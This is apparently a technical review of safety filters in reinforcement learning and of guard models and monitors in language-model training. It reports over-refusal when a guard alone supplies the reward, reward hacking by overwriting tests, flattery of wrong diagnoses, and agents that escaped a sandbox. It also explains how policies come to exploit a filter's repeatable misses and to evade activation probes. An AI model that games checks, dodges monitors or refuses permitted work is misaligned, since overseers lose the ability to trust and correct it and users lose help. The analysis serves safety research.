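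Penalties can also discourage useful actions. Huang and Ontañón replaced the mask in their strategy game with a penalty for each invalid choice. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, 0.1 reduced the return from 40 to 30, and 1 reduced it to zero. On the three larger maps, no penalty produced an average return above 1. The policies usually learned to avoid invalid choices but rarely gathered any resources. A penalty used alongside a filter should cause less trouble, because the filter still replaces each bad proposal with a reasonable action. This fits the good results for correction penalties in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

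Even a large penalty doesn't always prevent dependence on the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment with a version of Snake in which the policy tries to win by cutting off a rival snake. In one setup, the policy lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked an action. Shielded policies did better during training. But after 270,000 episodes of training, the researchers ran each policy for 1,000 games without a shield. The policy trained without a shield beat all the others, including the penalised one.

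One possible explanation is that a penalty addresses only one cause of dependence. It discourages unsafe proposals in the states the policy visits, but the filter still keeps the policy from reaching other states. An unshielded snake often gets into tight corners and learns which ones it can escape, while a shielded snake may rarely encounter them.

Phasing the filter out gradually can address both causes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so some unsafe proposals take effect and the policy visits the states that follow. The resulting accidents may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

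### Training with a filter, a penalty, both or neither

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained policies with both a filter and a penalty, intending to remove the filter afterwards. Their filter uses a *control barrier function*, written h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. In their navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter requires that

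rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

for some constant k. If k is 1 per second, a robot half a metre from a wall may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and one 10 centimetres away at up to 0.1. A robot that always obeys this rule gets closer and closer to the wall but never reaches it. The filter projects any proposal that breaks the rule, using a single formula that adds little to the computing time.

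The penalty has two parts. One grows in proportion to how far the proposal breaks the rule. The other is exp(−d²/σ²) − 1, where d is the size of the correction and σ is a constant, so it never falls below −1. Suppose the robot proposes to approach the wall at 1 metre per second when the limit is 0.5. The first part is −0.5 and, with the σ of 0.5 that Yang and colleagues used, the second is about −0.63. They multiplied the sum by 100, so this proposal would lose 113 points, which far outweighs the 20 points per step that the robot earns for moving towards the goal at full speed.

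They trained four types of policy with PPO and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often each reached the goal.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter but no penalty for being corrected is a strong example of filter dependence. With the filter off, it did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, so a general lack of safety training can't explain the whole drop. Training through the filter seems to have made the policy itself less safe.

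The penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement in the unfiltered policies. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test environments. When Yang and colleagues added random noise to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty reached the goal in 91.7% of environments, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. That gap is too large to come from the choice of test environments, though it could still reflect variation between training runs. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented safety violations and sped up learning.

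The two policies trained without a filter were tested only without one. If the penalty-only policy also reached 99% with a filter added in deployment, faster learning would be the main reason left to run the filter during training in a simulator.

They also trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For the stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the robot's swinging foot and the next riser, so the rule teaches the robot not to hit the riser with its foot. Running without a filter after training, the robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed wooden stairs indoors and concrete stairs outdoors. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its foot and stumbled when running a policy trained without the filter or the penalty.

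These demonstrations are impressive, but they give little evidence of how much the filter contributed. The high-step test compared a policy trained with both the filter and the penalty to one trained with neither. The navigation results suggest that a policy trained with only the penalty might have done nearly as well. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many trials the robot ran, so its failure rate is unknown.

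### Has the policy internalised the constraint?

Yang and colleagues say that their policies internalise the safety constraint and can operate safely without a filter. The navigation results support a modest version of this claim. Their policy usually proposes safe actions by itself in environments like those it trained in, while the policy trained with only the filter doesn't.

The claim is weaker if it means that the policy no longer needs a filter. The policy trained with both failed in 7.3% of environments when run without the filter and in 1.0% when run with it. A sevenfold increase in failures may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into a cardboard box, but not for a car. Removing the filter also removes the mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee applied to the executed actions and not to the actions the network proposed.

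A policy can behave well in familiar environments without having learned a general rule. The imitation-trained policies in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* had no collisions in the scenes they trained on, but collided in up to 13% of cases when the number of agents rose to 16. A network has to generalise from its training data and may do so badly, whereas a filter that calculates distances applies the same rule however many agents there are.

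### If the filter stays on

Some methods, such as the one in *Turning Safety into Competence*, never remove the filter, so the policy's dependence on it may be harmless. Oh and colleagues' theorem supports this view when the filter is perfect, since the theorem holds even if every action the policy proposes is unsafe.

On this view, a correction penalty may not be worth adding. *FAITH* leaves safety out of the reward so that the policy never has to trade safety off against performance. The navigation results of Yang and colleagues also fit this view. With the filter on, the policy trained with a penalty reached the goal in 99.0% of environments, compared with 98.8% for the one trained without it.

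The argument holds only if the filter always runs and is always right. A sensor fault can break either condition. Yang and colleagues point out that noisy estimates of a robot's position make filters hard to use on real humanoids, which is one reason they want a policy that works without one.

A policy that depends on the filter also gives it more chances to fail. In the 2D docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, PPO policies trained through the implicit fallback filter without a penalty needed 137 overrides per run. Policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding needed 0.6. If the filter missed one unsafe proposal in a thousand, regardless of which policy made it, an unsafe action would get through about once every seven runs with the dependent policies and once every 1,600 runs with the others.

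## Training against a filter that makes mistakes

That comparison assumed that the filter misses the same share of every policy's unsafe proposals. In practice the share depends on which unsafe actions the policy proposes, because a filter usually recognises some better than others. Before training starts, engineers can measure a filter's *catch rate*, the share of unsafe proposals that it overrides. But training then changes which actions the policy proposes, and reinforces any unsafe action that passes the filter and earns a high reward.

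### How a 95% catch rate can fall to zero

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions at every step.

| Action | Initial probability | What the filter does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | Lets it through | 1 |
| Unsafe, caught | 9.5% | Overrides it | 0 |
| Unsafe, missed | 0.5% | Lets it through | 2 |

One in ten of the policy's proposals is unsafe, and the filter catches 95% of those. The policy earns an average of 0.91 per step. It would earn 1 by always proposing the safe action and 2 by always proposing the unsafe action that the filter misses, so a policy that fully maximises reward ends up proposing the missed action every time. The unchanged filter then catches none of the unsafe proposals, and its override rate falls from 9.5% to zero.

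In a simple model of training, each update multiplies an action's probability by e^(ηr), where r is the action's reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Once the step sizes add up to K, training has multiplied each initial probability by e^(Kr), apart from the rescaling.

| K | Safe | Unsafe, caught | Unsafe, missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
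| 0 | 90.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 72% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 4% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 0.04% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.8% | about 0% | 99.2% | about 0% |

Early in training, at K = 1, unsafe actions take effect almost three times as often as before, although training seems to be going well by other measures. The average reward has risen to 0.98, the override rate has fallen by more than half, and unsafe proposals have dropped from 10% to about 5%.

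If the missed action earns 0.8 instead of 2, the safe action is the best choice, and training ends with the policy always proposing it. At K = 5 the missed action's probability has fallen from 0.5% to 0.2%, and it keeps falling. The catch rate also drops, to 26%, because training discourages the caught action faster than the missed one. The lower catch rate does no harm, since unsafe proposals of both kinds now make up less than 0.3% of the total.

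### When training selects for misses

A missed action has to pay better than the best safe action over the whole run, not just at the moment the policy takes it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and each missed action has a probability q of causing a crash that ends the run. Always acting safely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Always proposing the missed action is worth

2 / (1 − 0.99(1 − q))

which is less than 100 if q is above about 1%. Training therefore discourages misses that soon lead to a crash. It favours misses whose harm is rare, delayed or absent from the reward. A delivery robot that passes too close to pedestrians, for example, saves time on every trip and seldom hits anyone.

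The miss also has to be repeatable for the policy to exploit it. Suppose the filter can recognise every unsafe action but fails at random 5% of the time, perhaps because a sensor drops a reading. Its catch rate is still 95%, but proposing an unsafe action now earns 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 on average, far less than the safe action. The policy can't learn which unsafe proposals will get through, so it learns to stop making them.

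This protection disappears if overrides don't reduce the reward. If the filter's substitute earns 1, the same as the safe action, an unsafe proposal earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. The policy then learns to propose unsafe actions all the time. The filter still catches 95% of them, but unsafe actions take effect on 5% of steps instead of 0.5%. A penalty of more than about 0.053 per override makes the safe action better again. The penalty doesn't deter the policy from exploiting a repeatable miss, because the filter never overrides the missed action, so the penalty never applies.

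Finally, the policy has to try the missed action during exploration. If the action has a probability of 0.5% at each step, the policy will try it about once every 200 steps. If the probability is one in ten billion, the policy has only a 1% chance of trying it in a training run of 100 million steps. The policy can also reach the missed action gradually if each small change towards it slightly increases the reward.

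Training has produced such failures in practice. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) found that a learned blocker stopped every simple catastrophe but failed on some complex ones because the agent discovered cases the blocker missed. The arithmetic applies to any filter with repeatable errors, including the guard models that check a language model's output.

### Learned false alarms

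A filter can also block safe actions. Suppose a policy proposes an ordinary safe action worth 1 on 95% of steps and a safe shortcut worth 1.5 on the other 5%. The filter misclassifies the shortcut as unsafe and replaces it with a stop worth 0. Under the same model of training, the policy learns to avoid the shortcut, even though it is the best option, and by K = 5 proposes it only about once in 2,800 steps.

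Correcting the filter doesn't immediately undo this. The shortcut would now earn 1.5, but the policy rarely tries it and has to rediscover it, much like the "descend" action in the experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues.

A gentler override does less damage. If the filter replaced the shortcut with the ordinary action, both proposals would earn 1, so training would not favour either. The policy would keep proposing the shortcut 5% of the time and would benefit as soon as someone corrected the filter. Adding a correction penalty would teach the policy to avoid the shortcut needlessly again, because the penalty applies even when the override is a mistake.

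False alarms can also be harder to detect than misses. A miss can lead to an accident, which someone may notice. After a false alarm, the blocked action never takes effect, so the record contains no evidence that it would have been safe. Retraining the filter only on executed actions may therefore not correct the error.

### Guarantees and margins

A filter that provably has no misses would solve the problem of selection, because the proof covers every possible proposal and so holds however training changes the policy. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues relies on such a filter.

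However, the proof is only as reliable as its model of the machine. For example, the simplified filter in *FAITH* ignored the limit on the moving point's acceleration and, at its loose setting, failed to keep any run safe.

Engineers can allow for such errors by adding a margin, so that the filter rejects actions that look only barely safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses several neural networks that each predict whether a walking robot will avoid failure over the next stretch of time. It combines their predictions using conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst part of a distribution.

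Suppose five networks estimate the chance of staying safe at 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The average of all five is about 90%, but the average of the two lowest is 77.5%. A filter that required 85% would accept the action if it used the first average and reject it if it used the second. Ju and colleagues also train the policy to reduce its mismatch with the filter. In simulation, their four-legged robot had fewer catastrophic failures under noise, pushes and changes of terrain, and its returns remained competitive.

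Margins work best when the filter's errors are small or its networks disagree. But training favours the errors that earn the most reward, which may not be small, and networks that learned from the same data may all be confidently wrong about the same action. A larger margin also causes more false alarms.

Another approach is to train the filter against an adversary, as in *Turning Safety into Competence*. The tests covered both policies that had trained through the filter and policies that hadn't, so they give some indirect evidence about whether training selects for actions the filter misses.

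| Policies, all tested with the filter on | Race: games without a violation | Attack and defence: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained through the filter | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Trained without it, four methods | 84.3% to 91.5% | 69.1% to 76.6% |

The policies trained through the filter did not break the rules more often than the others, which suggests that training had not steered them towards the filter's misses. The rules of the game probably helped, because a robot that breaks a safety rule loses immediately, so exploiting most misses would hurt a policy more than it helped. A task that rewarded unsafe behaviour would be a harder test. The paper leaves formal guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

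### Why retrain the filter

A learned filter that is accurate on its training data may be unreliable on the actions a new policy proposes. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a robot that handles a bag. If the safety data come from a policy that only tries to avoid failure, they may contain no attempts to grasp the bag. The safety network then has few examples of the robot dragging the bag along a table to learn from, though it will have to evaluate such actions once the robot starts working.

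Retraining the filter while the policy learns can fill this gap. It can also correct a miss that the policy has already found. If the filter in the three-action example learned to override the missed action, that action would earn 0 and the safe action would again be the best choice.

### FAITH

*FAITH* trains four neural networks. The task policy proposes actions, and a *safety critic* estimates Q_h(s, a), the worst harm the machine will suffer if it takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. Harm is positive when the machine breaks a safety limit, so an action looks acceptable if Q_h is zero or less. A *backup actor* learns to choose the action with the lowest predicted harm. The critic needs this actor to estimate how low safe behaviour can keep the harm.

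The fourth network is the filter. It receives a proposal a and learns to output an action b that minimises

‖b − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q_h(s, b) + δ)

The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposal. The second penalises predicted harm, where δ is a safety margin and λ is the weight on safety.

If λ is too small, a policy can get unsafe actions past the filter by exaggerating its proposals. Suppose Q_h = b − 5 and δ = 0 for the vehicle that crashes above a speed of 6. With λ = 4, the filter lowers a proposal of 7 to 5, but it lowers a proposal of 9 only to 7, which causes a crash. With λ = 10, the filter lowers every proposal between 5 and 10 to 5.

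During training, the task policy acts through the current filter, and PPO updates the policy from this fresh experience while the filter stays fixed. The critic, backup actor and filter learn from a large store of old and new experience. At first the filter lets almost every proposal through, so the policy can have accidents, which is acceptable in a simulator. λ rises as training proceeds.

The store keeps old unsafe and nearly unsafe experience. As the policy improves, it produces fewer examples of danger, and without the old ones the critic could stop recognising danger. The backup actor also takes control in some runs, and data from those runs goes into the store but never into the PPO updates. The filter trains on random proposals as well as stored ones, so it has a chance to correct a missed danger before the policy finds it.

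The researchers tested several changes to this procedure on the moving point and the simulated car, with three training runs for each version.

| Version | Point: return | Point: safe runs | Car: return | Car: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| New policy, finished filter held fixed | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| No runs by the backup actor | −221.6 | 83.9% | 18.2 | 97.7% |
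| A quarter of the usual maximum λ | −208.2 | 0.01% | 19.0 | 95.3% |
| Half the usual maximum λ | −220.5 | 99.99% | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| Double the usual maximum λ | −221.4 | 100% | 17.9 | 100% |

With a quarter of the usual λ, the point broke its limit in almost every run. The policy's return of −208.2 was better than the best safe controller's −219.4, so the policy was benefiting from unsafe actions that the filter allowed. Doubling λ kept every run safe but slightly lowered the average return, as a stricter filter probably would.

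Removing the backup actor's runs made the results less reliable. The average safety rate of 83.9% and its reported spread fit two training runs that were always safe and one that was safe only about half the time. The paper suggests that the critic had to evaluate actions unlike those in its data.

The fixed-filter experiment directly tests whether training selects for the filter's misses. A new policy trained for a full run against a filter that no longer changed, and on the point task it could earn more reward by leaving the permitted range. It stayed safe in 99.98% of test runs. This suggests that the finished filter had few misses the policy could reach, at least on a task where each action is a single number. A policy trained for a different task might visit states where the filter is less accurate.

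All these safety figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers saved three late versions of each policy and tested the safest. If a policy drifted in and out of unsafe behaviour during training, this choice could hide it.

### Dyna-style safety augmentation

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to avoid accidents during training as well. Their method learns a model of how the machine moves and trains the filter entirely inside that model, where a crash does no damage. The model consists of seven neural networks, and the method uses it only where their predictions agree closely enough.

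Each round has three steps:

1. Train the model on real experience from earlier rounds.
2. Train a new filter in the model. The previous round's policy, with some noise, proposes the actions in half of the simulated runs, and pure noise proposes them in the other half. The filter has to avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain.
3. Freeze the filter and train a new policy through it for 40,000 real steps, along with simulated ones. A correction penalty equals the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

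The real experience from the third step then improves the model for the next round. As the model becomes reliable over a wider area, the filter can permit more actions. Many of the filter's early overrides are false alarms, blocking safe actions because the model doesn't yet have enough data to show that they are safe.

In every round, the method restarts the filter and the policy from random weights and deletes the data they learned from. It keeps the data for the model, which contain executed actions and their physical consequences. Those data describe only the machine, so they stay valid when the filter changes.

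Eisele and colleagues train the filter to avoid both kinds of error. It receives a reward of 1 for each step inside the safe and certain region, a penalty of 100 for leaving it, and a small penalty for being restrictive. Many simulated runs start shortly before an earlier failure, to give the filter more training in those situations. Others start from states in high-return runs, where false alarms would reduce the return most. Removing the penalty for restrictiveness lowered the policy's return, and removing the special starting states led to more failures.

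They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In one, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without dropping the pole or running off the end. In the other, a two-legged robot has to walk without leaning too far or moving its body too high or too low.

The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the three comparison methods. On the cart task, no training run had more than one failure. Among the safe methods, it got the highest return on the cart task and about the same return as the best of the others on the walking task. A similar method without a safety mechanism got a higher return on both tasks.

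The failure counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. They used 30,000 steps of this data for the cart and four million for the walking robot. Existing records could replace this data, but gathering four million steps on a new physical robot without a filter might cause many of the accidents the method is meant to prevent.

On the cart task, the filter became less restrictive, and the policy eventually reached a goal far outside the initial data. The filter was still somewhat more restrictive than necessary, since the five successive models that the researchers checked made accurate predictions well beyond the trusted region as well as throughout it. On the walking task, the return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues identify the trusted region's slow expansion in high-dimensional problems as a limitation.

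These results don't show how well the filter would work if policies had longer to find its misses. Each policy had only 40,000 real steps before the researchers replaced the filter, so a rare miss might never have come up.

### Why the convergence proofs no longer apply

Retraining the filter also changes the problem the policy is learning to solve, because the filter is part of the policy's environment. Convergence proofs like that of Oh and colleagues require a fixed environment, so they don't cover training during which the filter changes.

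In the three-action example, proposing the missed action earns 2 until the filter is retrained to catch it, and 0 afterwards. An algorithm that averages equal amounts of data from both periods estimates the reward as 1, which is wrong for both the old filter and the new one. *FAITH* limits this problem by giving PPO only fresh data, and Eisele and colleagues limit it by emptying the policy's records between rounds.

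Fresh data don't guarantee that training will settle down, because the policy and the filter each change the other's data. Suppose the filter has two repeatable misses, A and B, each with a reward of 2, and retraining uses only recent experience. The policy learns A, so the filter learns to catch A. The policy then switches to B. After enough data about B, the filter may no longer recognise A, and the policy can switch back. Each update makes sense by itself, but together they repeat the same cycle. Keeping the old examples of A, as *FAITH* does with unsafe experience, makes this less likely without ruling it out.

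Freezing the filter at the end makes the environment fixed again, so an algorithm with a convergence proof can then approach the best policy for that filter. But if the filter has a repeatable miss that earns high reward, the best policy exploits it. In the three-action example, the algorithm converges to proposing the missed action every time.

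## Language models trained with a guard model running

Guard models are learned classifiers, so they have repeatable misses too, and a language model trained with one can learn to exploit them. What else the language model learns depends on where the guard is placed and how the training algorithm handles attempts the guard flags.

### Where the guard sits

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models built on Qwen3, an openly available language model. They label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. One version checks a complete answer, while a streaming version checks the user's prompt and then each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as the language model produces it, so the surrounding software can stop an answer before it is finished.

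A guard on the prompt acts before the policy proposes an answer. If it blocks a prompt during training, there is no answer to score, so the policy learns nothing about requests of that kind and may handle them badly if someone later removes the guard. A guard on the answer treats the whole answer as the proposed action and usually overrides it with a standard refusal.

The closest match to a robot's filter is a guard between an *agent* and its tools. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. The guard allows or blocks each call. If it blocks a call, the agent gets an error message and continues.

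A guard on tool calls can also prevent accidents during training. A harmful answer written in training goes to a grader, not a user, so the main reason to block it is to shape the policy, but a tool call takes effect at once. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their *sandbox*, the isolated computer environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

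### Eight attempts at one problem

Many language models now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that has no value function. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Every token in the attempt gets that advantage. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales it without changing its sign.

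Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two attempts succeed but the guard flags them, two succeed unflagged, and four fail. The mean reward is 0.5. If the guard does not affect training, the flagged attempts have an advantage of +0.5, like the other successes, so they become more likely.

For flagged attempts, designers can substitute a refusal or an error message, give the attempt zero reward, subtract a penalty, or discard the attempt from the update. The table shows the resulting advantages, using a penalty of 2, which lowers the reward of a flagged success from 1 to −1.

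| Treatment | Flagged successes | Unflagged successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Substitute, and the attempt still succeeds | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Substitute, and the attempt then fails | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Discard | no signal | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Zero reward | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Penalty | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Substitution can discourage the blocked output or reinforce it. If a refusal replaces the answer and the grader marks the refusal as a failure, the effect is the same as giving the answer zero reward. But an agent whose tool call is blocked may read the error message, find another route and succeed. Since every token shares the attempt's advantage, training then reinforces the blocked call along with the recovery.

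Discarding removes the reward for a flagged attempt without discouraging it, so flagged attempts can still become slightly more common. Suppose the policy chooses among these three kinds of attempt, each with its own score, and an update changes each score by a tenth of the summed advantages. Flagged attempts start at 25% of the total. One update raises them to 28.7% with no treatment. With discarding, they rise to 25.7%, because failures become rarer and the other two kinds each gain part of the lost share. Zero reward lowers them to 24.2%, and the penalty lowers them to 20.3%.

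Only giving flagged attempts zero reward or a penalty directly discourages being flagged, and zero reward does so weakly because it treats a flagged attempt like an unflagged failure. On a problem where every unflagged attempt fails, all eight rewards would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing. A large enough penalty still separates flagged attempts from unflagged failures. In the example, the penalty has to exceed two thirds, or the flagged attempts stay above the group's mean reward and training continues to reinforce them.

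The penalty can reinforce unsafe attempts that the guard misses. If one of the two unflagged successes is unsafe, the penalty doubles its advantage from +0.5 to +1. The penalty also raises the advantage of failing from −0.5 to 0, so a heavy penalty weakens the incentive to solve the problem at all.

### Penalising compared with discarding

The best controlled comparisons concern *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. The classifiers in these experiments, usually called monitors, run on finished attempts and affect only the training update. They aren't strictly safety filters, because they don't replace anything the policy wrote, but the experiments show how what a policy learns depends on how flagged attempts are treated.

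*Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function meant to test it. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in about one in a thousand attempts. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it cheated on 79% of test problems.

The researchers then added a monitor and either subtracted a penalty from flagged attempts, equal to the reward for a correct solution, or discarded those attempts and excluded them from the group average. With a monitor that made no mistakes, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero, while discarding left it at 0.9% and slowly rising. The monitor flagged only programs that overwrote the test and gave a wrong solution. Programs that overwrote the test but solved the problem still earned reward, and the researchers suggest that this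 sustained the habit of overwriting tests.

The experiment used five monitors, with three training runs for each monitor and treatment. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded flagged attempts and in one of the runs that penalised them. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. Discarding flagged attempts reduced the model's programming performance less than penalising them did, by about 2.3 percentage points at the same monitor accuracy. This is probably because penalising good code by mistake discourages the model from writing it, whereas discarding it only wastes the example.

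Discarding too many attempts can give the few missed cheats a large influence on each update, as happened in one run where the monitor removed more than half the attempts. In the example of eight attempts, suppose the four successes are two cheats and two honest solutions, and the guard flags one cheat and both honest solutions. Discarding the flagged attempts leaves one missed cheat and four failures, so the cheat's advantage is +0.8. A penalty would give the missed cheat a larger advantage, +1.25, but it would also give the caught cheat −0.75.

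In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) followed up with ten runs per setup, twice as many training steps on the programming task, and two more tasks. They compared discarding to two alternatives, a fixed penalty when the monitor's score exceeded a threshold and a penalty proportional to the score. They also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution.

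Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. Larger penalties suppressed it better but also made the policy more likely to learn ways past the monitor. With the largest graded penalty, the policy collapsed into giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs, which fits the arithmetic above, where a penalty makes failure relatively more rewarding.

Whether discarding helped depended on the monitor. Some monitors were *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity, and others were large language models that judged the text. Wong and colleagues recommend discarding with probes because a penalty taught the policy to change the activity the probe reads. Discarding avoided this, although the policy still learned to cheat in some of those runs. Discarding did not help when the monitors were language models.

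This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which a probe with a penalty prevented cheating completely. The probes' training data probably explains the difference. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while Wong and colleagues trained their main probes on other datasets. When they trained a probe on the loophole itself and used it with a penalty, it also suppressed the cheating.

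A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This is the same difference between random and repeatable misses described in the previous section, but in a language model.

Wong and colleagues also use expected reward to explain why a 90% accurate artificial monitor can work. Passing the tests earned 3, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. With a penalty of 3, cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.25 on average after penalties for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, cheating would earn more than honest attempts under a 70% accurate monitor (1.4 against 0.65), so expected reward can't fully explain why the artificial monitors succeeded.

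The comparison suggests that easier problems should help, because honest attempts at them earn more reward. When Wong and colleagues mixed in enough easy problems to raise the initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%.

They tested their recommendations on medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned half the reward of a correct answer. A penalty from a probe did not reduce this flattery. Discarding flagged answers, combined with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced it by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2 points. On a third task, writing biographies without invented facts, a similar combination with a probe reduced the invention by only 9 points, and discarding worked slightly less well than a penalty. No treatment on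 any task completely removed the unwanted behaviour without lowering performance.

A graded penalty worked well in *hacktrace* (2026), where researchers trained the larger Qwen3-8B on programming problems in groups of eight attempts. The reward was R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty's weight. Honest programs that also passed a hidden check made up 16% to 17% of attempts with the penalty and 3% to 6% without it. The penalty suppressed cheating and also increased the share of correct programs, presumably because cheating was no longer an easier way to earn the reward.

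None of the monitors blocked or replaced text during training, so these results don't measure filter dependence. In the comparisons by Wong and colleagues and in *Steering RL Training*, each monitor also stayed fixed during a run, so those comparisons don't show what happens when the monitor is retrained alongside the policy, as the filter is in *FAITH*.

### When the guard supplies the reward

A guard can also supply the whole reward. The Qwen3Guard paper trained Qwen3-4B this way, using only harmful prompts and attempts to trick the model into answering them. An answer earned 1 if the guard judged it safe and 0 otherwise. The training set excluded prompts for which eight sample answers were all safe or all unsafe, since a group with equal rewards gives no training signal.

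They also tried a *hybrid reward*, which starts from a second model's score for helpfulness. If the guard detects a refusal, the reward is at most −5, and if it finds the answer unsafe, at most −10. To avoid marking the policy with the guard that had trained it, the researchers had two other models judge the results. These are the percentages for the version that answers without reasoning first:

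| Policy | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard as the only reward | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

When the guard provided the only reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. A refusal is nearly always safe, and it gets the same reward as the most useful safe answer. If a careful answer passes the guard 90% of the time and a refusal passes every time, training favours the refusal.

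The number of harmless requests the policy refused is less clear. The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives one refusal rate without stating which prompts it covers. If the rate covers all 2,210, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

The hybrid reward avoided blanket refusals, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the helpfulness score from that of the refusal penalty, because both changed at once. The hybrid reward also lowered the score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9% to 51.2% in the version that reasons before answering.

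Changing the training prompts can also reduce refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) first trained a model with a safety reward on harmful prompts alone. Its answers became much shorter and it fell back on refusing. Adding ambiguous prompts, with a different reward for them, reduced refusals without making the model less safe. A policy trained only on harmful requests is never penalized for refusing, even if refusing would make it less useful in deployment.

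### Practice at OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The term *safety case* comes from industries such as aviation and means an evidence-based argument about a system's risks.

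The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their training environment. They also recommend hiding a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, from automated graders. A policy rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting problems.

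OpenAI's training has not always met this standard. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders saw the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training.

Unlike the graders, the monitors that look for dangerous behaviour read the available reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious violation and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing cost of running it.

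If an attempt loses reward because a monitor flagged its reasoning, the reward depends on that reasoning even though no grader has read it. Discarding the attempt has a similar but weaker effect, because the update then uses only attempts whose reasoning the monitor did not flag.

An alert that arrives minutes after an action can't stop it, but the sandbox can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access. Any tool call to an outside website therefore fails, which amounts to replacing the call with an error message. Training gives the policy no incentive to avoid such calls unless a failed call reduces its reward.

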